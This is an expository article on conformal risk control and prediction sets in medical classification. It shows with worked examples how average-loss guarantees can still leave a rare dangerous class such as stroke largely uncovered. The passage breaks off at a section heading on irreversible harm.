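# Limits of average-case guarantees in conformal risk control for rare dangerous outcomes

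## Prediction sets, calibration data and the cost of a missed class

Conformal risk control (CRC) adjusts the output of a trained prediction model so that its average loss on new cases stays at or below a limit the user chooses. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s to attach error guarantees to any model, good or bad. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the older method, which limits how often errors occur, to losses that can count some errors more heavily than others. In both methods, the guarantee applies to an average over many cases. A disease that appears in one scan in two hundred may contribute little to that average, so a system can meet its limit and still perform badly on that disease.

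### From one label to a set of labels

An ordinary classifier takes an input, such as a brain scan, computes a number between 0 and 1 for each possible label, and reports the label with the highest number. The numbers look like probabilities but aren't necessarily accurate, and a network can assign 0.98 to a wrong diagnosis. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that such failures are often silent, meaning that the user sees a label and no warning.

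A prediction set contains the labels that remain plausible for a single case. It may hold one label for an easy scan and four for a murky one. A doctor could then rule out the diagnoses outside the set and order tests for those inside it. This is safe only if the guarantee holds for the particular diagnosis the doctor rules out, which an average guarantee does not ensure.

A single threshold, λ, controls how inclusive all the sets are, and calibration consists of choosing it. Raising λ can add labels to a set but never removes one.

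### Calibration data and exchangeability

To choose λ, a developer splits the labelled data into a training set, used to fit the model, and a calibration set of n cases, kept out of training. A model usually does better on cases it was fitted to than on new ones, so calibrating on the training cases would overstate its accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes.

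The calibration cases are linked to a future case by exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy it. So do files drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Each file drawn changes what is left, so the draws are not independent, but every order is still equally likely.

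The assumption doesn't restrict the model or the shape of the data. Even the training data can come from a different source, as long as the calibration and test cases match each other. But the assumption fails easily in practice. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a hospital that calibrates on MRI scans, half of them from infants, and then uses the system on a patient population that is 5% infants.

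### Split conformal prediction on ten scores

The most widely used form of the technique is split conformal prediction, named after the data split just described. A miss is a prediction set that does not contain the true label. Suppose a classifier sorts scans into stroke, tumour and normal, the calibration set has ten scans, and the user will accept a miss in at most 20% of cases, so α = 0.2.

The first step is to score the calibration cases. A common score is one minus the number the classifier gave to the true label. If a scan shows a stroke and the classifier put 0.75 on stroke, the score is 0.25. High scores mark the cases where the classifier was badly wrong. Say the ten scores, in order, come out as

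0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33, 0.46, 0.62, 0.91.

The corrected quantile is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, so λ is the ninth score, 0.62.

For a new scan, the system computes the score the scan would have if each label were true and includes the label if that score is at most 0.62, so it includes every label to which the classifier gives at least 0.38. A scan with 0.52 on normal, 0.41 on stroke and 0.07 on tumour gets the set {normal, stroke}. A scan with 0.95 on normal gets {normal}. A scan with 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 on the three labels gets an empty set, which is an awkward feature of this particular score.

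The threshold is the ninth score, even though 80% of the calibration scores are already at or below the eighth, because the new case counts as an eleventh member of the group. Under exchangeability, and ignoring ties, its true-label score is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks. It therefore has a 9/11 chance (about 82%) of falling at or below the ninth calibration score, but only an 8/11 chance (about 73%) of falling at or below the eighth, which is short of the 80% target. This correction shrinks as n grows and is negligible for a calibration set of several thousand.

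The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though the prediction sets will be large. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random collections of labels, just big enough to reach the target. Very small calibration sets also produce large prediction sets. With three calibration cases and α = 0.2, the rule calls for the fourth-smallest of three scores, which doesn't exist, so every prediction set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

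The 82% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once a developer has calibrated a system on one set, its long-run coverage is fixed and may be above or below the target. For independent cases without ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when there are ten scores. With 1,000 scores and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

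### Coverage on average and coverage within a class

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The guarantee of split conformal prediction concerns marginal coverage, which averages over all cases and classes:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

Class-conditional coverage looks only at the cases whose true label is a given class y:

P(true label is in the set, given that the true label is y) ≥ 1 − α, for every y.

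Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate how much average coverage can differ from coverage within a group. In their example, one of two groups makes up 90% of the population, and the prediction sets always cover that group and never the other. The same arithmetic applies to classes. For example, two systems, A and B, could be compared on 1,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer.

| True class | Cases | Covered by system A | Covered by system B |
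|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 900 (100%) | 810 (90%) |
| Cancer | 100 | 0 (0%) | 90 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Both systems have 90% marginal coverage, so both satisfy a marginal guarantee at α = 0.1. Only system B has 90% class-conditional coverage, because system A's prediction sets never include cancer when cancer is present.

Marginal coverage is the average of the class coverages, each weighted by how common its class is, so how much a gain in one class can offset a shortfall in another depends on the imbalance. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), a study of classifiers for drug-like molecules, finds that when the classes are in a ratio of three to one, each extra percentage point of coverage for the majority lowers the minority's coverage by three points. At nine to one, as in the table, ten extra points for normal scans offset a shortfall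 of ninety points for cancer.

A real system need not fail this way, but a shared threshold makes such a failure more likely. Most of the calibration scores come from the common class, so that class largely determines λ. If the classifier also does worse on the rare class, more of that class's scores lie above λ. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports this pattern in HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images. The prediction sets met the overall target, but they over-covered nevus (the ordinary mole) and under-covered every other class, including melanoma.

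Class-conditional coverage for cancer is the share of patients with cancer whose prediction sets include it. This differs from the chance that a patient whose set omits cancer has the disease, which also depends on how common cancer is. Class-conditional coverage also doesn't guarantee coverage for each individual patient. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves that when inputs vary continuously, no method can offer useful coverage at every input without further assumptions about the data. Coverage for each class is a weaker guarantee, which a developer can achieve through Mondrian calibration, where each class has its own threshold.

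### When misses cost different amounts

Even perfect bookkeeping of coverage class by class leaves something out, because it counts every miss as one miss. Bates and colleagues open their paper with an MRI classifier for which this is plainly inadequate. They assign a loss of 100 to a prediction set that omits stroke when the patient has had a stroke, and a loss of 0.1 to a set that omits "normal" when the scan is normal. One missed stroke weighs as much as a thousand missed normal scans. Written out, the loss for a case with true label y is

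L(y, set) = L_y if y is not in the set, and 0 if it is,

with L_y = 100 for stroke and 0.1 for normal.

Conformal risk control limits the risk, which is the expected loss of the prediction sets. If every L_y equals 1, the risk is the probability of a miss, so a coverage guarantee is the special case in which all misses have the same loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with this 0/1 loss their algorithm picks the same threshold as split conformal prediction. With other losses, α limits the average loss per case, in whatever units the user chose, so α = 0.1 no longer means that one case in ten may go wrong.

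Researchers moved from coverage to risk partly because some errors are more harmful than others, and partly because some errors are partial. When a model outlines a tumour, the true answer is a set of pixels. Coverage counts an outline that captures 95% of them as a failure, whereas a loss equal to the fraction of missed pixels is 0.05 for the same outline. The same problem arises for photographs with several objects, where a prediction set may contain most of the correct labels but not all.

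In each of these examples, enlarging the set never raises the loss. CRC requires this property, called monotonicity, as well as a largest possible loss, the loss bound B, which is 100 in the stroke example. Monotonicity also means that the loss cannot penalize unnecessary labels.

Such a system can account for the loss from missing a label at two points, and the choice affects which labels are left out. One is the order in which labels are added to the set. Bates and colleagues multiply each label's estimated probability by its loss and add the labels with the largest products first. If the classifier gives stroke a probability of 0.02 and normal 0.90, and the losses are 100 and 0.1, the products are 2 and 0.09. Stroke is therefore added first, although the classifier rates it 45 times less likely. Bates and colleagues prove that if the probabilities were exactly right, no other way of building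 sets could achieve the same or lower risk with a smaller average set.

The losses can also enter through the choice of λ alone. In an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the same researchers gave each class a random loss between 0 and 1 but kept the ordinary ordering by probability, so the losses affected only how far down the list the threshold reached. They calibrated on 30,000 images and tested on 20,000, repeating this over 100 random splits. The risk stayed controlled at the intended level of 0.1, and the sets remained reasonably small. With the ordinary ordering, however, a label that the classifier rates at 0.02 enters the set only after every likelier one, however harmful its omission would be.

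They guarantee that the risk stays at or below α with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, whereas CRC bounds the expected loss averaged over that draw too.

### The running example

The calculations use a simplified version of the stroke case. A system handles 10,000 cases, each with one true label, and one class is dangerous and rare.

| True class | Cases | Share of all cases | Loss for a miss |
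|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous class | 50 | 0.5% | 100 |
| All other classes | 9,950 | 99.5% | 1 |

A set that contains the true label incurs no loss, however many other labels it contains. The prevalence π, the share of all cases that belong to the dangerous class, is 0.005, and the loss bound B is 100. The class miss rate m is the share of the 50 dangerous cases whose prediction set omits the dangerous class. The set-up does not fix m, which depends on the classifier and on the value of λ chosen in calibration.

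## What conformal risk control guarantees about expected loss

### The calibration rule

To calibrate under CRC, the developer computes R̂(λ), the average loss of the prediction sets on the n calibration cases, for each candidate value of λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues then choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

If no value of λ qualifies, the system uses the most inclusive setting, λ_max, which in classification normally puts every label in every set. The average loss never rises as λ grows, so a binary search can find the smallest qualifying value.

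After multiplying both sides by n+1, the rule requires the total calibration loss plus B to be at most α(n+1). In effect, the developer adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, B, and checks whether the average loss over the n+1 cases is at most α.

In the running example, where misses have losses of 100 and 1, suppose the calibration set has 1,999 cases, ten of them dangerous, and α is 0.2. The calibration losses plus 100 must then come to at most 0.2 × 2,000 = 400. Three settings of λ might give these (invented) results:

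| λ | Dangerous cases missed | Other cases missed | Total loss | Average loss | Average with the extra 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 90 | 390 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 80 | 280 | 0.140 | 0.190 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 30 | 130 | 0.065 | 0.115 |

If these were the only settings available, the developer would use λ = 0.90. At 0.85 the plain average is below 0.2, but the extra 100 pushes it above 0.2. The rule depends only on the total, so a setting that missed 280 ordinary cases and no dangerous ones would have scored the same as λ = 0.90.

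### The theorem and its conditions

With λ chosen this way, the expected loss on a new case is at most α:

E[L_new(λ̂)] ≤ α.

Here λ̂ is the chosen threshold and L_new(λ) is the new case's loss at threshold λ. The theorem holds for any model and any number of calibration cases, under the following conditions.

The guarantee requires the losses of the calibration cases and the new case, as functions of λ, to be exchangeable. The developer therefore has to fix the model, the loss and the order in which labels enter the sets before looking at the calibration data. If any of these were tuned on the calibration cases, it would be fitted to them but not to the new case, and the losses would no longer be exchangeable.

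The loss must be monotone, meaning that it never rises as λ grows, as in the running example. Otherwise, the expected loss under the rule can come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develop substitute guarantees for non-monotone losses. The theorem also assumes that the loss is right-continuous in λ, which ensures that the infimum of the qualifying thresholds also qualifies.

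At λ_max, the most inclusive setting, the loss must be at most α for every possible case. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on designing controllers from written requirements, explains that this condition ensures the risk level is attainable. Most classifiers meet it automatically because a set containing every label has zero loss. A system that never shows a doctor more than three labels might not meet it, since it could omit the dangerous class even at λ_max.

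Finally, B has to be the largest loss that any case could incur, including kinds of case missing from the calibration set. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) instead sets B to 0.95 of the largest loss in the calibration data. Its average losses still follow α closely, and lowering the factor to 0.8 made little difference. But the theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, which is risky when the largest losses are rare. In the running example, a calibration set of 200 independent cases has about a 37% chance of containing no dangerous case. The largest loss in it would then be at most 1, a hundred times too low.

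For losses with no upper limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest transforming the loss to a bounded range with an increasing function such as the inverse tangent. The guarantee then limits the average of the transformed losses, in which the most extreme outcomes count for much less than before.

The same researchers extend conformal risk control to quantiles of the loss, to several risks at once, and to population changes of a known form.

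### Why the rule works

The proof uses a threshold λ*, the smallest at which the average of the n calibration losses and the new case's loss is at most α. Such a threshold exists because every loss is at most α at λ_max. Nobody can compute λ* in practice, because that would require knowing the new case's loss.

The chosen threshold λ̂ is never below λ*. Whatever the new case turns out to be, its loss is at most B, so at any λ

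average of all n+1 losses ≤ n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1).

If the right-hand side is at most α, so is the left-hand side. Every λ that passes the rule would therefore also pass with full knowledge of the new case, so the smallest λ that passes with full knowledge is at most λ̂. If no λ passes the rule, the system uses λ_max, the largest threshold, so the bound still holds.

The term B/(n+1) accounts for the unseen test case by assuming it has the maximum possible loss, B. At λ = 0.90 in the table, the calibration losses add up to 280. The test case will add 0, 1 or 100, so the average loss over all 2,000 cases can't exceed (280 + 100)/2,000 = 0.19.

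The new case's loss at λ̂ is no greater than its loss at λ*, because λ̂ is at least λ* and the loss never rises with λ. It is therefore enough to show that the expected loss at λ* is at most α. The value of λ* depends on which n+1 losses are in the collection but not on which of them belongs to the new case. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any member of a given collection. Its expected loss at λ*, given the collection, is therefore the average of all n+1 losses at λ*, which is at most α by the definition of λ*. Since this holds for every collection, it also holds on average over collections.

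Snell and Griffiths (2025) derive the same rule differently in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*. They sort the calibration losses from smallest to largest, add B at the end, and treat the share of future cases that falls into each gap between neighbouring losses as unknown. For independent cases with continuous losses, the n+1 shares follow a known distribution regardless of how the data are distributed, and each share is 1/(n+1) on average. Assigning each gap the loss at its upper end gives a pessimistic estimate of the risk, and the mean of this estimate is exactly the left-hand side of the CRC rule. CRC therefore uses the mean of a distribution of possible risks and ignores its spread.

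### How close the expected loss comes to α

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

E[L_new(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n+1).

The lower bound on expected loss needs stronger conditions than the upper bound. The cases must be independent draws from one population, losses can't be negative, and for any λ fixed in advance, the chance that a case's loss jumps at exactly that value must be zero. Classifiers with continuous scores normally satisfy the last condition.

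Half of the gap comes from the imaginary worst case in the rule. The other half arises because the average loss changes in steps as λ moves, so the search may stop a little short of the limit. Under the stated conditions, the losses of two cases almost never jump at the same λ, which limits each step to a single case's contribution. For some losses the gap comes arbitrarily close to 2B/(n+1), so no general proof could give a smaller bound.

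With 1,999 calibration cases and B = 100, the gap is 0.1, and the expected loss in the example lies between 0.1 and 0.2. With 19,999 cases, it lies between 0.19 and 0.2. Given enough calibration data, CRC is efficient because the sets are barely larger than the limit requires, but the expected loss is also close to α, the most the user has agreed to accept.

The rule also shows why 0/1 losses lead back to split conformal prediction. B is then 1, and the total calibration loss is the number of cases whose score is above λ. The condition becomes

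(number of scores above λ + 1)/(n+1) ≤ α,

which is the same as requiring at least (n+1)(1−α) scores at or below λ. For the ten brain-scan scores and α = 0.2, one score may lie above the threshold, because 2/11 is 0.18, but two may not, because 3/11 is 0.27. The smallest threshold that leaves only one score above it is the ninth score, 0.62, the same answer as before. With 0/1 losses the gap in the lower bound is also only half as large, 1/(n+1), which Angelopoulos and colleagues regard as a curiosity with little practical importance.

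### What the expectation averages over

The expectation in the theorem runs over the calibration cases and the new case together. When the loss depends only on the true class, it can be written as

expected loss = average over calibration sets of [sum over classes of (share of the class) × (loss for a miss) × (miss rate of the class at λ̂)].

The guarantee averages over calibration sets, so the expected loss with one particular set can exceed the bound, just as coverage can fall below its target. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that using the same calibration set for every test case makes their results positively dependent. A hospital with an unlucky calibration set gets no benefit from another hospital's lucky one, although the theorem averages over both.

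The guarantee also applies to a single random new case, which makes it weaker than a guarantee about a whole batch. With 90% coverage, the chance that the prediction sets contain the true label in all of 20 new cases approaches 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, as the calibration set grows. The guarantee also does not carry over to selected cases. In the textbook's example, a laboratory follows up only the drug candidates with high predicted values. Coverage among these candidates can be far below the target even though it is correct on average over all candidates.

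In the sum over classes, a low loss in one class can offset a high loss in another, as in marginal coverage, but the size of the losses now also affects how much one class offsets another. The average also combines mild errors with severe ones. When a model outlines polyps (growths on the lining of the gut) and the loss is the fraction of pixels missed, an average loss of 0.1 could mean that the model misses a tenth of every polyp, or that it outlines nine out of ten polyps perfectly and misses the other one entirely.

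Some methods also aim to control the risk for individual inputs. *ReCIRC* (2026) does this by modeling how risk varies from one input to another. Its bound on the average risk holds no matter how inaccurate the model is, but its control of the risk for individual inputs is approximate and depends on the model being accurate.

### Guarantees for one calibration set

The high-probability guarantee of Bates and colleagues, whose method is called risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS), has a second number for the user to choose, δ:

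P(risk at λ̂ ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The risk here is the expected loss with λ̂ held fixed. With δ = 0.1, which Bates and colleagues suggest as a representative value, at least 90% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true risk is within the limit. The 2025 survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* suggests this may be the more relevant guarantee in practice.

To guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the risk is below α, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold λ, a number that is at least as large as the true risk with probability 1 − δ. The developer then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and all larger ones. The simplest such bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average calibration loss when losses are between 0 and 1. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, this margin is 0.034,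 so the average calibration loss must be below 0.066 for the bound to stay under α = 0.1. CRC would accept an average of up to 0.0991 on the same data.

Bates and colleagues give the Hoeffding version only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds. Even so, the safety margin of RCPS shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that of CRC in proportion to 1/n. The RCPS theorem also assumes independent draws, not just exchangeability.

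Angelopoulos and colleagues compared CRC with RCPS on polyp images, using between 25 and 300 calibration cases and α = 0.1. The risk under CRC was 50% closer to α than under RCPS with δ = 0.5, and CRC ran 14 times faster. Closeness to α is a sensible measure for a user who wants the smallest sets that meet the limit on average, but much less so for one who wants to stay below α, because a method whose risk is centred just under α will exceed it for many calibration sets.

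*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) points out that CRC has no parameter for the failure rate, so any one calibration set may yield a threshold whose risk is above α. The main polyp experiment gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the values were roughly normal, about 45% of them would be above 0.1. Part of the spread comes from the limited number of test images rather than calibration, but with half the standard deviation, about 41% would still be above 0.1.

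Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, counted such failures for a stricter kind of risk, the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. They used the same collections of polyp images, with a limit of 0.2 and 800 calibration images in each of 1,000 trials. A CRC-type method, whose guarantee averages over calibration sets, met the limit in 65% of trials. Their own RCPS-type method, with a target of 80%, met it in 83%. Its median prediction set was modestly larger in this experiment, at 8.45 times the area of the polyp compared with 7.98. Snell and Griffiths also provide assurance about the calibration set at hand, by choosing λ using the whole distribution of possible risks instead of its mean.

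RCPS controls risk with high probability over the calibration data but only on average over the test data, as Huang and colleagues explain in their comparison of the methods. A hospital that sets δ to 0.01 can be 99% confident that its average loss is at most α, but that average still pools scans showing strokes with normal scans. Lowering δ further would only increase the hospital's confidence in the bound on that average.

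### The four experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on four tasks, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and repeated each test over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

The first task was outlining polyps in images pooled from five public collections, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels missed. For MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the loss was the fraction of correct labels missing from the prediction set. On ImageNet, the system could give a broader category when it was unsure, and the loss measured how far its answer was from the true class in a hierarchy of categories. The last task was answering questions from the Natural Questions collection, with a loss of one minus the best word overlap between any answer in the set and any accepted answer.

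| Task | n | Test cases | α | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Lower bound, α − 2B/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp outlines | 1,000 | 781 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 | 0.0980 |
| MS COCO | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 | 0.0995 |
| ImageNet hierarchy | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 | 0.0499 |
| Natural Questions | 2,500 | 1,110 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 | 0.2992 |

At the reported precision, all four means fall between the theoretical lower bound and α. This is strong evidence that the method does what the theorem describes, but weaker evidence about how it performs in deployment, because randomly splitting a single archive guarantees that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable.

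The paper reports no results by class, such as miss rates for the 80 kinds of object in MS COCO, and no separate risk for any of the five polyp collections. The four losses treat all classes alike, so no experiment tests a case where missing one class is worse than missing another. In an earlier ImageNet experiment, Bates and colleagues did assign a different loss to each class, but they also reported only the overall risk and the set sizes. A mean risk of 0.0996 on MS COCO is compatible with a miss rate of about 10% for every kind of object, but also with near-total failure on a few rare ones.

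## How a bounded average can leave a rare class uncovered

### The risk as a sum over classes

When the loss depends only on the true class, the risk is the sum over classes of prevalence times loss times class miss rate. In the running example, with m for the miss rate of the dangerous class and m₀ for the miss rate of all the others, this becomes

risk = 0.005 × 100 × m + 0.995 × 1 × m₀ = 0.5m + 0.995m₀.

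Missing every dangerous case adds 0.5 to the risk, and missing every ordinary case adds 0.995. The dangerous class therefore contributes only a third of the largest possible risk, 1.495, even though each dangerous miss carries a hundred times the loss of an ordinary one. Conformal risk control limits the sum but does not determine how it divides between the two classes.

### What the limit implies for one class

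Neither term can be negative, so the dangerous class's term cannot exceed α by itself. If L is the loss for missing a dangerous case, then π × L × m ≤ α, and therefore

m ≤ α/(π × L).

The risk limit alone implies no stronger bound on m, because the other classes might have no misses, in which case the dangerous class could account for all of the allowed risk. Since a miss rate cannot exceed 1, the bound does not restrict m when α is at least π × L.

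With a 0/1 loss, L is 1 and π × L is 0.005. A user who sets α = 0.05, a common choice, gets a bound of 0.05/0.005 = 10, which rules out nothing. This α allows an average of 500 misses in 10,000 cases. Those misses could include all 50 dangerous cases and 450 ordinary ones, and overall coverage would still be 95%. To guarantee that the system misses at most a tenth of the dangerous class, the user would have to set α to 0.0005, which allows an average of only five misses in 10,000 cases of any kind.

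If a dangerous miss has a loss of 100 and an ordinary miss a loss of 1, the same α = 0.05, now in units of loss, limits the total loss over 10,000 cases to 500. The system can then miss at most 5 of the 50 dangerous cases, or 10%. Missing four dangerous cases and 100 ordinary ones, or 500 ordinary ones and no dangerous ones, would also satisfy the guarantee. At α = 0.2, the level in the earlier calibration example, the limit allows 20 dangerous misses, and at α = 0.5 it allows all 50.

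The miss rate in this bound, like the expected loss it comes from, is an average over calibration sets. The high-probability guarantee of Bates and colleagues gives a stronger bound. If the risk is at most α for at least 90% of calibration sets, then m is at most α/(π × L) for at least 90% of them.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) apply the same inequality to groups of patients who share a feature such as age. They show that if a method's marginal miss rate is at most αδ, its miss rate is at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. To protect every group of 10% or more at the 95% level, a developer would need 99.5% marginal coverage. They call this solution unsatisfactory because the predictions become so wide, but they also prove that no method can do essentially better if it must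 protect every possible group of that size, whatever the distribution of the data. This impossibility result concerns arbitrary groups defined by features, so it doesn't prevent a developer from protecting one class named in advance if the calibration set has enough cases of it.

### What happens when the losses are rescaled

Researchers often rescale losses so that the largest is 1. Bates and colleagues do so, without loss of generality, when they derive their confidence bounds. In the running example, dividing the losses by 100 turns them into 1 and 0.01. If the user also divides α by 100, the calibration rule picks the same threshold λ.

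The problem arises when the user keeps an α that looks reasonable for a number between 0 and 1. On the new scale, missing the entire dangerous class adds 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 to the risk, so any α of 0.005 or more allows it. Bates and colleagues expect users to choose values between 0.001 and 0.1, and most of that range would permit a system to miss all 50 dangerous cases.

| Loss for a dangerous miss | Loss for any other miss | α | Bound on m, α/(π × L) | Most dangerous cases the system can miss |
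|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 5 |

Under the rescaled loss in the sixth row, a system could return an empty set for every one of the 10,000 cases and still average well under 0.05. The losses would add up to 50 + 99.5 = 149.5, an average of about 0.015. Empty sets would also pass the CRC rule on a calibration set of 1,999 cases with ten dangerous ones, at (29.89 + 1)/2,000, or about 0.015, so the user could have a valid guarantee for a system that never names a diagnosis.

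To avoid this mistake, a developer can multiply each class's prevalence by its loss before calibrating and compare the product with α. The limit does not protect any class whose product is at most α.

### Why classifiers tend to use the allowance on rare classes

The bound is the worst case the guarantee allows, and a system could in principle spread its misses evenly. With a shared threshold it usually doesn't, partly because the rare class has little effect on the threshold. With 1,999 calibration cases, ten of them dangerous, a 0/1 loss and α = 0.05, the rule allows 99 scores above the threshold, and all ten dangerous cases can be among them. Deleting those ten cases from the calibration set would move the threshold by fewer than ten places in the ranking of the ordinary scores.

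The classifier's structure adds to the problem. In a typical neural network, the last layer has one row of weights for each class, and the network scores each class by multiplying its row by an internal representation of the input. If two rows match the input equally well, the one with the smaller length (norm) produces the smaller score. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) note in *Predicted Class Correction* that when the training data are imbalanced, rarer classes tend to have shorter rows. The classifier then gives rare labels low probabilities, which push the nonconformity scores of rare cases above the threshold.

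Rarity is only part of the explanation. Even a common class can be hard to cover if its row lies close to those of other classes, because such classes are easy to confuse. Octadion and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which the row for one class of audio equipment lies close to several others. Under the shared threshold, the sets included any label with a probability of at least about 3.4%, but they contained the true label for only 65.8% of this class's images. (This is an extreme case, since they chose the class for having the lowest coverage among those they had set aside.) Their predictions of which classes needed a looser threshold were significantly worse when based on class frequency alone than when based on a fuller description that included the arrangement of the rows.

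Better probabilities would not remove the problem. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* finds poor coverage of the minority class even though its base classifiers were only mildly miscalibrated, with average gaps of 4 to 10 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Even a classifier that gives the correct probabilities can leave out a rare class. Suppose the 50 dangerous scans look exactly like 2,450 ordinary ones. The correct probability of danger is then 50/2,500, or 2%, for each of these scans, and the dangerous cases all have a score of 0.98. Scores that high will probably fall among the top 5%. If they do, the shared threshold excludes the dangerous label from the prediction set of every dangerous scan.

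Leaving the label out is also the efficient choice if the only aim is marginal coverage. Including it would add a label to 2,500 sets to prevent 50 misses, when the limit already allows 500. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) characterises the smallest sets that meet a target for a weighted average of class coverages. These sets include a label when its probability for the case, multiplied by its class's weight and divided by its class's prevalence, is above a threshold. For marginal coverage, the weights equal the prevalences and cancel out, so the sets contain the most probable labels.

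Consistent with this account, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) reports average minority-class coverage of 30.5% under a 90% marginal target in a benchmark of 315 dataset-model combinations.

### Is expected cost the right target?

A defender of CRC can accept all of this and still blame the choice of α rather than the method. If losses of 100 and 1 correctly describe the harm, a user who sets α = 0.5 has accepted an average loss as large as the one from missing every dangerous case. The defender would add that decision-makers should care about expected cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) takes this position on classifiers in general and proposes judging them by expected regret, the extra cost of using a model compared with the best possible decision rule under a given cost structure. Accuracy, the most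 common measure in the papers it reviewed from two 2024 machine-learning conferences, gives every error the same cost.

On this view, equal coverage of classes is a separate requirement, and sometimes a harmful one. Another class might have 50 cases, like the dangerous one, but a loss of only 1 per miss because the condition is harmless. Missing all of them would add 0.005 to the risk. Raising the class's coverage from zero to 90% would prevent 45 units of loss, less than a single dangerous miss causes, and could add a label to thousands of sets. A developer who requires 90% coverage for every class would have to raise it anyway.

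Any weighted average of class coverages implies a relative loss for a miss in each class. Dividing the running example's risk by its maximum, 1.495, gives a weighted average of the two miss rates, with about 33% of the weight on the dangerous class and 67% on the rest. Weighting the two groups equally would be the same as setting the loss for a dangerous miss at 199. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) introduced macro-coverage, the plain average of coverage over all classes, for problems with many rare classes. Macro-coverage therefore assigns a larger loss to a miss the rarer its class, whether or not the class is dangerous.

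Macro-coverage doesn't protect a particular class either. By the same argument, a class with weight w has a miss rate of at most α/w. Ding and colleagues test their methods on plant photographs of 1,081 species, so each species would have a weight of 1/1,081. A macro-coverage target of 90% would allow a system to miss every example of 108 species. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the user choose the weights, so a hospital could put half the weight on stroke. It would then have to justify that choice, much as it would have to justify a loss of 100.

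So the defence succeeds against the idea that every class deserves the same coverage, but only if the losses are set correctly and their sum adequately measures harm.

#### Uncertain costs

A loss of 100 for a missed stroke is an estimate, and the guarantee is only as accurate as that estimate. If the true loss is 1,000, a system that meets the limit of 0.05 could have a true average loss of 0.5, ten times what the user agreed to. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) acknowledges, for a related method, that a decision-maker's utilities can be hard to define, and leaves robustness to wrongly specified utilities for future work.

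A defender can reasonably use the average of the plausible losses per miss. For a fixed set of misses, the total loss is proportional to the loss per miss, so this average gives the correct expected loss. But the average can depend mostly on the least certain part of the estimate. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a loss of 100 per miss and a 10% chance to a loss of 10,000 should use 1,090, of which 1,000 comes from the 10% chance. At α = 0.05, using 1,090 instead of 100 lowers the bound on m from 10% to about 0.9%, or less than one case in 50. A higher loss per miss also requires more calibration data.

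A direct limit on the class miss rate requires no numerical estimate of the harm, and it remains valid when estimates of the harm change. Someone still has to judge how serious the misses are when setting the limit, for example by deciding that a 10% miss rate is acceptable and 20% is not.

#### Irreversible harm

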